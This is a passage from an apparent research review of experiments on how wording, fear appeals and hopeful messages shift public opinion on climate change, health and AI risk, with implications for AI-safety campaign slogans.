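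They also ran an experiment with 2,267 members of an American survey panel in the spring of 2009. They asked some respondents whether the world's temperature had been "going up", a phenomenon called "global warming", and others whether it had been "changing", a phenomenon called "climate change". The share who thought it was happening was 67.7% for global warming and 74.0% for climate change. Republicans accounted for most of the difference, with 44.0% believing in global warming and 60.2% in climate change. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two wordings, at 86.9% and 86.4%.

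Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to contradict "warming" but not "change", and that "global warming" more strongly implies that humans are responsible, which many conservatives doubted. Belief among Democrats may already have been near its maximum, or their opinions may have been firmer. The study measured whether people believed the problem exists, and people can believe that without supporting a carbon tax.

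The result did not replicate when Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *“Global warming” versus “Climate change”*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They found that 88.8% believed in climate change and 88.0% in global warming, a difference well within chance, and conservatives did not respond to the wording either. The terms may have come to mean much the same thing in the decade between the studies. Belief was also much higher overall than in the first study, which left less room for any wording to raise it.

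The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) points out a flaw in both experiments. Besides using different names, one version asks about temperatures going up and the other about temperatures changing. Someone who thinks temperatures go up and down could reasonably doubt the first and accept the second. The large effect among Republicans in 2009 may therefore be partly due to the different question.

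In a much larger European study, *Global warming vs. climate change frames*, Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023) put four questions to about 30,000 people by telephone in 30 countries. In the question about whether the phenomenon exists, more than the name differed. One group was asked if the Earth's temperature had been increasing and the other if the climate was changing, and belief was higher in the second group. The other three questions differed only in whether they said "global warming" or "climate change". The name had no effect on how worried people were or whether they blamed human activity, and at most a slight effect on how bad they expected the consequences to be. People on the left and right responded alike.

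American results are more mixed. Stefkovics and Zenovitz list two later experiments in which Schuldt's team reproduced the 2009 pattern. One of these also found an effect on support for limiting greenhouse gas emissions. Another researcher's survey found no effect on worry. The name may have had some influence on American conservatives for a time, but campaigners elsewhere could not have relied on it.

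#### Stronger words

Many climate advocates wanted a more alarming name for climate change. In 2019 the Guardian told its writers to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" because "climate change" sounded too gentle for a catastrophe. Advocates of AI rules face a similar choice between "risk" and "extinction".

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested the new terms in mock tweets of news stories. They varied both the term and the focus of the story, which was the effects of climate change, action to address it, or both. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), the terms had no effect on fear, hope, belief in collective efficacy, support for policies or intended political action, though "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. But news about the effects of climate change increased fear and weakened belief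 in efficacy, according to the New Statesman (2021), which gives the sample as 2,333 people.

Familiarity may be part of the reason. In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to questions that used one of five terms. Grist reported that about 70% said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". The dramatic terms did not make the problem seem more urgent. Support for climate policies varied less than concern, but was also lowest for "climate justice".

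USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”* reports that only a third of respondents recognised "climate justice", compared with 88% for "climate change". Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also found that people who did not know a term were generally less concerned and less supportive of policies, and they recommend using familiar terms. The evidence on familiarity is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign the terms but not people's familiarity with them. People who haven't heard of "climate justice" may follow the subject less and care less about it for that reason. The term also raises fairness between rich and poor, which some people who worry about the climate don't want to discuss. Among Republicans, 37% were concerned about "climate change" and 23% about "climate justice".

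*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024) reports the broadest test. Its two experiments, with 6,132 participants in total, compared ten terms ranging from "greenhouse effect" to "global boiling". Participants read a definition of the problem that used one of the terms, then said how willing they were to act. The first experiment covered 63 countries, and 74% of participants were willing to act. The second repeated the test with 1,601 Americans, and 57% were willing. The term made no difference in either experiment.

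Goldwert and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit the assumption of no effect with how well they fit the assumption of some effect. This can distinguish evidence of no effect from the inconclusive result of a study that was too small. In both experiments the data strongly favoured no effect. *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action* (Young, 2025) reports that the American experiment also found no influence on concern or on support for policies such as carbon taxes. However, all participants read a definition first, which may have made the terms more interchangeable than they are in a headline.

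Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) disputes the conclusion that word choice doesn't matter. Its author, who once ran a newsroom, argues that journalists should choose accurate words whether or not those words motivate anyone, as when they had to decide whether to call the events of 6 January 2021 at the US Capitol a protest or an insurrection. The term "climate change" also doesn't indicate who is responsible. These are good reasons to choose a name carefully, but they concern accuracy and blame more than persuasion. The piece makes a stronger point about outcomes: in the study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, terms affected concern, though they had less effect on support for policies.

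### The "socialist" label

"Socialist" is a more provocative word than "emergency", and Republicans have often used it against popular welfare policies. In *Viewed from Different Engels?* (2021), Ozer and two colleagues tested whether the label reduces support for such policies. In 2019 they asked 800 Americans to rate Social Security, welfare and free college on a seven-point scale. Half were told that such policies are popular in many socialist countries, and half that they are popular in many capitalist countries. Average support differed by only 0.03 points, and chance could easily produce a much larger difference. Even people who strongly preferred capitalism did not respond to the label.

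In a second experiment, the researchers showed 530 people an invented news article that blamed the shortcomings of the government's Covid-19 stimulus bill on either socialism or capitalism. Among readers who liked socialism best, about 18% thought the criticism fair when it blamed socialism and 82% when it blamed capitalism. Yet approval of the government's response to the pandemic was about the same whichever version people had read. It differed by party instead, with Republicans more favourable than Democrats while Donald Trump was president.

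People can therefore feel strongly about a word without changing their opinion of the policy. This evidence has limits, though. Ozer and colleagues compared "socialist" only with "capitalist", not with an unlabelled version, reasoning that opposite labels should produce the largest possible difference. The 2019 wording was also mild, since a policy can be popular in socialist countries without being socialist. Most Americans have known Social Security all their lives, so one word was unlikely to change what they thought it was.

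### Liked or remembered

Advertising research suggests that it is hard for a campaign slogan to be both likeable and memorable. In *Intel Inside* (2024), Brady Hodges, Zachary Estes and Caleb Warren analysed more than 800 brand slogans, then ran laboratory experiments and a field study. People preferred slogans that were easy to process, meaning short ones with common, abstract words and no brand name. But they were more likely to remember slogans that were longer, used rarer and more concrete words, and included the brand name.

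The explanation is that people read an easy phrase smoothly, which feels pleasant, but they give it little thought and soon forget it. If this also holds in politics, "Pause AI" should be easier to remember because it contains its organisation's name, but slightly less likeable. However, the slogans tested were for commercial brands, and people can remember "defund the police" and still vote against it.

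### When wording changed support

The table compares the main experiments, including whether the wording also changed what people were judging.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Difference | Did the wording change what people judged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on Persuasion | Best and worst of five slogans | Support for a ballot measure | 6.5 points | Not formally, but one slogan suggested replacing police |
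| Good Authority | Protests "against police brutality" or "to defund the police" | Support for the protests | About 20 points | Yes, the goal was different |
| Smith and colleagues | Two definitions of "defund the police" | Support for defunding | 0.59 on a five-point scale | Yes, the policy was different |
| Schuldt and colleagues | "Global warming" or "climate change", 2009 | Belief that it is happening | 6.3 points | Partly, "going up" became "changing" |
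| Soutter and Mottus | The same wording, about ten years later | Belief that it is happening | 0.8 points, within chance | Partly, as in 2009 |
| Feldman and Hart | "Change", "crisis" or "emergency" | Policy support and intended action | None found | No |
| Goldwert and colleagues | Ten climate terms | Willingness to act | None found | Hardly |
| Ozer | "Socialist" or "capitalist" countries | Support for welfare policies | 0.03 on a seven-point scale | No |

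Support changed most when the wording led people to picture a different policy or goal, and little or not at all when it gave something familiar a more dramatic or loaded name. This fits the expectancy-value model described earlier. A slogan that suggests police will disappear changes what people expect a measure to do, while calling a known problem an "emergency" mostly repeats that it is serious.

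Much of this pattern could also be explained by people having more settled opinions on some issues than others. Respondents had heard about climate change and Social Security for years, but they had never heard of Measure A, so the slogan was a large part of what they knew about it. None of these experiments separates the two explanations, because the unfamiliar policies also had the slogans that differed most in meaning. A researcher could separate them by testing near-synonyms on an unfamiliar policy, or slogans that imply different policies on a familiar issue.

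Both explanations suggest that wording could matter more for AI rules than for climate change. Few people have firm views on how a licence for advanced models should work, and the current slogans imply quite different policies, from a temporary halt to a permanent ban. But a slogan that gains support by suggesting a milder policy than the campaign wants could lose that support once people learn the details.

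## Experiments with frightening and hopeful messages

Giving climate change a more alarming name did little to change people's opinions, but a name doesn't describe any harm. Fear appeals are messages that do, and researchers have tested them since the 1950s, mostly to find out how to persuade people to stop smoking, get vaccinated or drive more safely. Experiments with hopeful messages came much later, and many of them are about climate change.

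### How well frightening messages persuade

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, meaning it averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. It covers 127 papers on fear appeals, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each study, some people saw a frightening message, and others saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The studies measured attitudes, intentions, behaviour or a mixture of these, which Tannenbaum's team averaged into one score per sample. On average, fear appeals moved people in the intended direction, with a *d* of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

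To see how large this effect is, pick one person at random from those who saw a frightening message and one from those who didn't. If the scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, the chance that the first person agrees more with the message is

Φ(*d* / √2) = Φ(0.29 / 1.414) = Φ(0.205) ≈ 0.58.

Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a value, and √2 appears because the difference between two random people's scores varies more than a single person's score does. A message with no effect would give a chance of 50%, so the average fear appeal raises it by 8 percentage points. The messages were much better at causing fear than at persuading. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the average *d* for fear was 1.00, which corresponds to a chance of 76%.

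The average does not reliably predict the effect of any single message, because chance accounts for only about 15% of the variation between the results. Some of the remaining variation depends on what the message contained and what it asked people to do.

| Feature of the message | Average *d* with the feature | Average *d* without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assures people that the response works or that they can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.21 |
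| Asks for a one-time action, not a repeated one | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Stresses both how severe the harm is and the reader's own risk | 0.39 | 0.12 (stresses neither) |
| Stresses only severity | 0.23 | 0.12 (stresses neither) |
| Uses the word "death", with answers collected the same day | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The differences in the first two rows are the clearest, but they come from comparing separate studies, and messages that ask for a vaccination may differ in many other ways from messages that ask for regular exercise. For severity and personal risk, the intervals are too wide to rank the combinations with confidence. Messages that stressed only severity had clear effects on attitudes and intentions but not on behaviour, where the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42. The extinction warning also stresses severity, but it doesn't indicate how likely extinction is or when it might happen.

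Whether a fear appeal should mention death matters for a slogan that ends in "everyone dies". Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from terror management theory and found support for none of them. They concluded that messages were equally effective whether or not they mentioned death. However, messages that mention death may well be weaker at first, because the intervals for the average same-day effects barely overlap (0.04 to 0.27 with death mentioned and 0.25 to 0.44 without). The difference didn't persist in the 14 samples where researchers waited more than two weeks to measure the effect. Messages that mentioned death had an average *d* of 0.35 in those samples. The least favourable result was for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. Their average effect was −0.11 (interval −0.41 to 0.18),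 which is consistent with no effect.

Making a message more frightening seems to help only up to a point. In the 21 samples where researchers compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the middle one (*d* = −0.05). The interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a moderate advantage for either message is still possible.

The conclusion that fear appeals have "no identified circumstances under which they backfire" means only that no category of message, behaviour or audience had an average effect clearly below zero. Individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and others in which pictures of sick children, meant to make the risks of not vaccinating more vivid, increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

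### The dispute over efficacy

Many researchers think these averages overstate how well fear appeals work. The disagreement is mostly about what happens when people are frightened but see no good way to respond.

Witte and Allen reported in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* that strong fear increased both acceptance of the message and defensive reactions such as avoidance. A campaign could therefore persuade some people while driving others away, and the average would show only the net effect. Peters, Ruiter and Kok thought that earlier reviews had relied on too many weak studies, so their 2013 review, *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, not just intentions.

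Six studies met these conditions. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31) but had no clear effect when efficacy was low. Similarly, raising efficacy helped only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). *Reactions to threatening health messages* reports that the effect of threat under low efficacy was negative and almost statistically significant. Peters and colleagues therefore advise using threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign increases efficacy.

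Gerjo Kok, Peters and others went further in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), arguing that frightening people changes their behaviour only in rare circumstances and that the evidence does not support using fear appeals. They rely partly on the example of smokers, who often doubt that they can quit. The article drew at least seven published replies. The psychologist John Malouff disputes its standard of evidence in one of them, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*

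The two analyses measured different things. In 154 of the samples Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, people saw fear appeals with no statement about efficacy, and the average effect was still positive. But people can feel capable without reading such a statement; drivers, for example, already know how to put down a phone. Peters and colleagues analysed six experiments in which researchers deliberately made efficacy high or low. This is a better test of the theory, but six studies are too few to establish that fear does harm. Leaving efficacy out of a message probably weakens it, but it is still uncertain whether frightening people who feel helpless makes them less likely to act.

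This distinction matters for AI because few people have any experience of what would control it. If a frightening message about driving doesn't say how to avoid the danger, drivers can work that out with common sense. Someone who reads "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has to judge whether the danger can be controlled from their general opinion of governments and treaties, which may not be high.

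#### Which kind of efficacy matters

Most earlier reviews had grouped statements that the recommended action works (response efficacy) with statements that people can carry it out (self-efficacy). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated them in an analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and counted only effects on intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had an average *d* of 0.35 when they stated that the action works and 0.18 when they didn't address whether it works. Statements that people could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with them and 0.31 without).

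The overall average was 0.31, close to the 2015 figure, but this is not an independent replication because all but 15 of the comparisons came from studies that Tannenbaum's team had already collected. There is also little evidence for the finding about self-efficacy, because only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy on its own.

A smaller analysis isolates the effect of efficacy better. It used 19 comparisons in which everyone saw a frightening message, but only some people also read that the recommended response works and, in some comparisons, that they could do it. Those people had stronger intentions or did more, and the average effect was large (*d* = 0.79). However, the analysis covered only 2,166 people, and some of the comparison groups read that the response *doesn't* work, which exaggerates the benefit of adding a reassuring sentence. In the main analysis, frightening messages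 that cast doubt on their own recommendation didn't backfire on average, and still had a positive effect of 0.23.

"Sign for a treaty to ban it" contains no information about response efficacy by the standard that Bigsby and Albarracín used. A campaign could add that countries have already banned biological weapons by treaty, or that governments stopped the destruction of the ozone layer. Either statement is short enough for a poster. A sceptic could reply to the first that the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty for years.

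Adding advice to a frightening message doesn't always help. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) tested three versions of a Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses. The 230 participants, nearly all from Mexico, watched videos about the harm their own habits could cause. One group saw only the videos, a second then received practical advice and learned that the diseases were preventable, and a third received the same advice before the videos. The groups didn't differ detectably in perceived efficacy or in their intention to change. The theory doesn't predict an effect from advice that fails to raise perceived efficacy, and with about 75 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

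### From smoking to political risks

Smokers who quit because they fear cancer get most of the benefit themselves. But one citizen can hardly change the risk from AI, even by doing everything a campaign asks, and any reduction protects neighbours who did nothing just as much.

Response efficacy is also harder to believe in when the response is political, because several things have to go right. Suppose that Ruth, the invented baker, is considering whether to sign a petition for an AI treaty. For it to work, enough people must sign, the government must take notice, other countries must agree and the treaty must actually stop developers. If she gives each step an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a chance of

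0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

A smoker has to succeed at only one thing, though it is hard. Ruth's signature is also one of many thousands, so her contribution to that 6% is tiny. She may still sign because it feels right or because her friends have.

However, political messages have some advantages over health messages. Supporting a policy in a survey takes no willpower, and signing a petition is a one-time action, the kind that fear appeals promoted best. Warnings may therefore change opinions on AI policy more easily than health research suggests, but recruit activists less easily.

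There is little direct evidence outside health. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. In the 11 comparisons on environmental or social issues, the average effect on intentions and behaviour was only 0.06. For a similar category of 13 samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Their figure includes attitudes, so one possible reason for the gap is that frightening messages about public problems change opinions more than actions, but the samples and statistical methods also differed. Participants in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues were on average about 23 years old, and two-thirds were female. Fear appeals worked slightly better in samples with more women, so the average effect could be lower in the general public.

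#### Pandemics and nuclear war

Vaccination resembles AI policy more than smoking does, because each person's safety depends partly on what others do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies, 35 of them on Covid-19 vaccines. Of the 38 that measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear appeals significantly increased intention, and 4 found a negligible or negative effect. About two-thirds of the studies on other vaccines found a significant effect, compared with 10 of 21 on Covid-19, although chance could explain that difference. Significant effects were also more common in non-Western countries (82% of studies) than in Western ones (35%).

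Counting significant results is a crude method, because small studies can easily miss real effects. Many of these experiments also compared a message about the losses from refusing a vaccine with one about the gains from taking it, so both groups heard a reason to get vaccinated. The review still gives little reason to expect a frightening message to work reliably during a crisis.

One reason may be that people were already afraid. *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance* reports a study of the extended parallel process model during the pandemic, with a design that a journal approved before the researchers collected data. Changes in how threatening people found Covid-19 did not predict whether they intended to take precautions. The paper suggests that perceived threat was already high enough to make people consider a response, so raising it further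 made no difference. If so, warnings about AI should work best on people who haven't thought much about the danger, and would become less effective as the subject became familiar.

Nuclear war is an even closer comparison to AI, because it could kill a large part of humanity and governments control the weapons. In 2023, Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. Half saw short infographics on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes famine. All participants then considered a hypothetical Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Those who had seen the infographics showed less support for nuclear retaliation, by 16% in the US and 13% in Britain.

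This result is encouraging for campaigns that warn of catastrophe, because brief material about an unfamiliar danger changed opinions on what a government should do. But Ingram's respondents could easily see how the policy would cause the harm, since retaliation would burn more cities. A warning about AI has to connect the danger to a rule such as licensing, and people can accept the danger without believing that the rule would prevent it. The infographics also taught most people something new, so support may have fallen as much because of the information as because of fear.

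### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

Most experiments compare one or two messages on one outcome, often with students from one country. A megastudy tests many messages at once on the same outcomes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is a megastudy on climate change with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. This total excludes about 24,500 people who finished the survey but failed an attention check or a practice task.

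The team invited researchers around the world to propose ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, received 36 proposals and chose 11. One presented gloomy facts about the effects of climate change. Another aimed to make climate change feel closer by describing recent disasters in the participant's region and asking how such events would affect family and friends. A more hopeful text described collective action that had worked, such as the effort to restore the ozone layer. Two were writing exercises, in which participants wrote a letter for a young child to read in 2055 or wrote to their present selves from 2030. The other six reported the agreement among climate scientists, appealed to patriotism, or described what other people think and do. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

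Everyone then answered questions on three outcomes in random order, and the survey ended with a tedious task.

| Outcome | Measure | Most effective message or exercise | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Agreement with four statements, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% |
| Policy support | Agreement with nine proposals, such as carbon taxes, from 0 to 100 | Letter to a future child | 2.6% |
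| Sharing information | Willing or unwilling to post a fact about eating less meat and dairy | Gloomy facts | 12.1% |
| Effort | Pages of number-searching completed, from 0 to 8, each of which paid for a tree | None | None |

The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1%, by far the largest gain in the study. This fits other research which found that negative news spreads well online. The study only measured whether people said they would post, and this measure excluded the third of participants who didn't use social media. Still, a campaign that depends on people passing on its slogan could benefit from a frightening one.

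The effects on belief and policy support were much smaller, partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and average policy support about 72, which left little room for either to rise. The letter to a child raised policy support most, but it required several minutes of thinking and writing about a particular person, an experience a slogan could hardly reproduce. A slogan might allude to future children, but the experiment doesn't show that a mere mention would have any effect.

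The effect of the gloomy message also depended on how strongly people already believed in climate change. It lowered support for climate policies among those whose belief was low to moderate, from 0 to about 65 out of 100. The exact cut-off is uncertain because the researchers asked about belief only after the message and had to estimate what it had been before. The message also made many sceptics more willing to share information, so a campaign that counted only shares would have judged it a success despite the drop in their support for the policies.

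For AI, this is the most worrying result in the study. Most participants already believed in climate change, so the loss of policy support among sceptics didn't show in the average. Advanced AI is a less familiar threat, and many people may start out unsure whether it could cause human extinction. If they respond as climate sceptics did, a frightening slogan could lose more support than the study's average suggests. But they may respond differently, because many climate sceptics have repeatedly heard and rejected the argument about climate change, while people unsure about AI may never have heard the argument about extinction.

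#### Why people planted fewer trees

To have a tree planted, participants had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could do up to eight pages or stop at any time. About half completed all eight, and the average was 5.2 pages. Nothing the team tried increased the average, and the gloomy message appeared to reduce it.

The gloomy message, the letter to a child, the message about local disasters and an invitation to work together with others all appeared to reduce tree planting. These four took the longest to complete. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people set aside a limited amount of time for a survey, so those who spent longer on a message had less time left for the trees. Gloom might also make people feel that planting a tree is pointless, but that would not easily explain all four results.

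When the researchers adjusted for how long people took, five of the other messages seemed to increase tree planting, including the one about scientific agreement. Some negative effects remained, so time may not be the whole explanation. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned how long people took. Someone who reads slowly and carefully may also be more willing to search for numbers, which would distort the adjustment. A better test would give every group a task of the same length, or let people donate money with one click.

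The study is therefore weak evidence that frightening messages discourage action, but better evidence that an effect on one outcome doesn't guarantee an effect on another. In every group, people who supported more policies planted more trees, yet the letter that raised average policy support did not raise tree planting.

Expert judgement could not replace the experiment. In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The scientists predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but both groups predicted effects on tree planting poorly compared with simple rules, such as assuming that no message would work.

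### Does hope do better?

A hopeful message might keep people from feeling helpless, but it could also make them think the problem is under control. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two small experiments on belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. In one, about 100 students in California read an article on the dangers of global warming that ended with either a bleak outlook or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical of global warming after the bleak ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In the other experiment, people whom the researchers had reminded of a just world were more sceptical after watching a frightening video and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

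Feinberg and Willer's explanation is that climate change will harm children who did nothing to cause it, so people who want to see the world as fair can protect that belief by doubting the threat. The slogan "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" could provoke the same reaction, because billions of people would die as a result of a few developers' decision.

The 63-country study offers only partial support for this. Its gloomy message lowered policy support among people with weak belief in climate change, but it didn't lower average belief, and the researchers didn't measure belief in a just world. Feinberg and Willer's samples were too small to support a firm conclusion about the public, so it would be risky to choose or reject an AI slogan based on their results.

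In a 2016 study, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding showed people either optimistic news about progress in limiting carbon emissions or pessimistic news about the lack of it. Those who read the optimistic news were less motivated to help reduce emissions, because they saw less risk and felt less distress. Hope was only weakly related to motivation.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the hopeful messages differed. Feinberg and Willer's ending gave readers a reason to act by describing solutions that people could still adopt. Hornsey and Fielding's message reported progress that had already happened, which can make action look less necessary. An AI campaign has the same choice between "We can make AI safe if we pass a law" and "AI is getting safer".

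A later American megastudy supports the first kind of hope. Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and others tested 17 interventions on 31,324 people and measured outcomes that included public, political and financial advocacy on climate change. The most consistently effective intervention emphasised that people can achieve something together and that taking action feels good, and it increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This is a much better result than the tree-planting task produced, and advocacy is closer to what AI campaigns want from their supporters.

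But this is only limited evidence that hope works better than fear. The message combined two claims, so the result doesn't show whether efficacy or the promise of feeling good made the difference. It also worked best among Democrats, most of whom already accepted that climate change is a problem. In the earlier 63-country study, the text about successful collective action raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, but it had little effect on sceptics and didn't increase tree planting. The more secure finding across both studies is that evidence of collective success can strengthen support among people who already see a danger.

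Health researchers have run many more direct comparisons, usually between messages about the benefits of doing something and messages about the disadvantages of not doing it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a 2007 meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which messages about benefits were more effective at persuading people to prevent disease. Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen, who published the meta-analysis, found that the advantage was tiny and came mainly from messages about dental hygiene. Their finding therefore gives campaigners little reason to prefer a positive slogan. Describing benefits or disadvantages also doesn't necessarily make people feel hope or fear.

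The results of newer vaccine studies are also mixed. Limbu and Huhmann describe one study in which hopeful images were better than frightening ones at convincing people that new Covid-19 variants were a threat. In another, a message about losses reduced hope, so people thought less about the message and were less willing to be vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. But in several other studies in the same review, messages about losses worked better than messages about gains.

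#### Emotions are not levers

Daniel Chapman, Brian Lickel and Ezra Markowitz objected in 2017 to the search for the right emotion. They argued that researchers and campaigners treat emotions as though a set amount of fear or hope would produce a set amount of action. An emotion is only part of a person's response to a problem, and it depends on their values, what happened before and what seems possible. It also changes as the person thinks and acts. Someone might be frightened by a warning, feel hopeful at a campaign meeting a week later and become angry when a politician ignores them.

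The results above fit this objection well. The same gloomy facts increased sharing and lowered some people's support for policies, and hope had opposite effects depending on what people were hopeful about. Emotion can still matter and experiments can still be useful, but a campaign can't infer much from one frightening message beating one hopeful message, because the two almost always differ in their facts, proposed response and demands on the audience.

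Campaigners can also combine fear and hope. The communication researcher Robin Nabi calls a change of feeling during a message "emotional flow", and a common suggestion is to begin with a threat and end with a solution. The extended parallel process model implies the same order, since it expects people to assess the danger before they look for a response. The strongest evidence for combining the two emotions comes from the health experiments in which frightened people responded much better after reading that the recommended action works. The evidence on order is weaker, and Moussaoui and colleagues found no clear difference between putting the advice before the threat and after it.

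A slogan has room for little of this sequence, but it could include a threat and a remedy. A message with both could do well simply because people like the remedy, so a researcher would have to randomly assign people to see the threat, the remedy, both or neither. The researcher could then check whether the threat adds anything once people have seen the remedy, and whether the remedy has more effect on people who have also seen the threat.

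## Randomised experiments with messages about AI

Experiments on climate change and health can only suggest how people will respond to warnings about AI, a subject on which many have no settled view. Several research teams have tested messages about AI directly, using headlines, articles and invented speeches rather than slogans. Some asked participants whether AI is dangerous, some asked whether governments should regulate it, and some asked both.

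### Headlines about extinction

Some critics, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, worry that talk of AI ending humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They also suspect that this distraction suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call the first claim the distraction hypothesis and test it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total.

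The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Another 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain took part in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group in each experiment read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introductory text. A second group read five headlines about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the style would be the same across topics.

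The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, which is common on such a scale, *d* would be 0.25 to 0.28. That is close to the average of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals on other subjects.

Results on present harms were less consistent, and some of them could easily be due to chance, because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effects at all and the tests were independent, about

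69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

of the tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold, and the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁹ ≈ 97%.

Hoes and Gilardi therefore give two p-values for each result. The ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect. The adjusted p-value is higher, to allow for the number of tests. The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group.

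| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capacity to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
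| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction hypothesis. Its adjusted p-value is just above the significance threshold, and someone who knew only that experiment might reasonably have sided with the critics. But scores rose slightly in the June experiment, which used the same scale. It also had more participants, and each rated every harm rather than one chosen at random, so its averages should be more reliable.

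The increase in belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. In June, it was about 6% of the range on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale in the same experiment, it was only about 3% of the range, and after adjustment it could be due to chance. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can think that AI could cause a disaster without expecting it to.

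In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, which is a fair summary. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted. The evidence that one worry adds to another is thin, though, because it consists mainly of the 0.18-point rise in February. The experiments also measured how much individuals worry, while many critics are concerned about legislators' time and newspaper space, which are harder to divide between two issues than a person's worry is.

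People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. More surprisingly, they expected an existential disaster to have about as much impact as the present harms or the benefits. The ten-point scale may have been too crude to show a difference. Or people may not have pictured what the statements described, in which case a slogan as explicit as "everyone dies" might convey the severity better than a newspaper headline does.

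Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. These outcomes matter most to a campaign, but the article reports results only for beliefs about AI. It therefore shows that extinction headlines can make people think AI is more dangerous, but not whether those people also want stricter rules.

### Fear, hope and a pause

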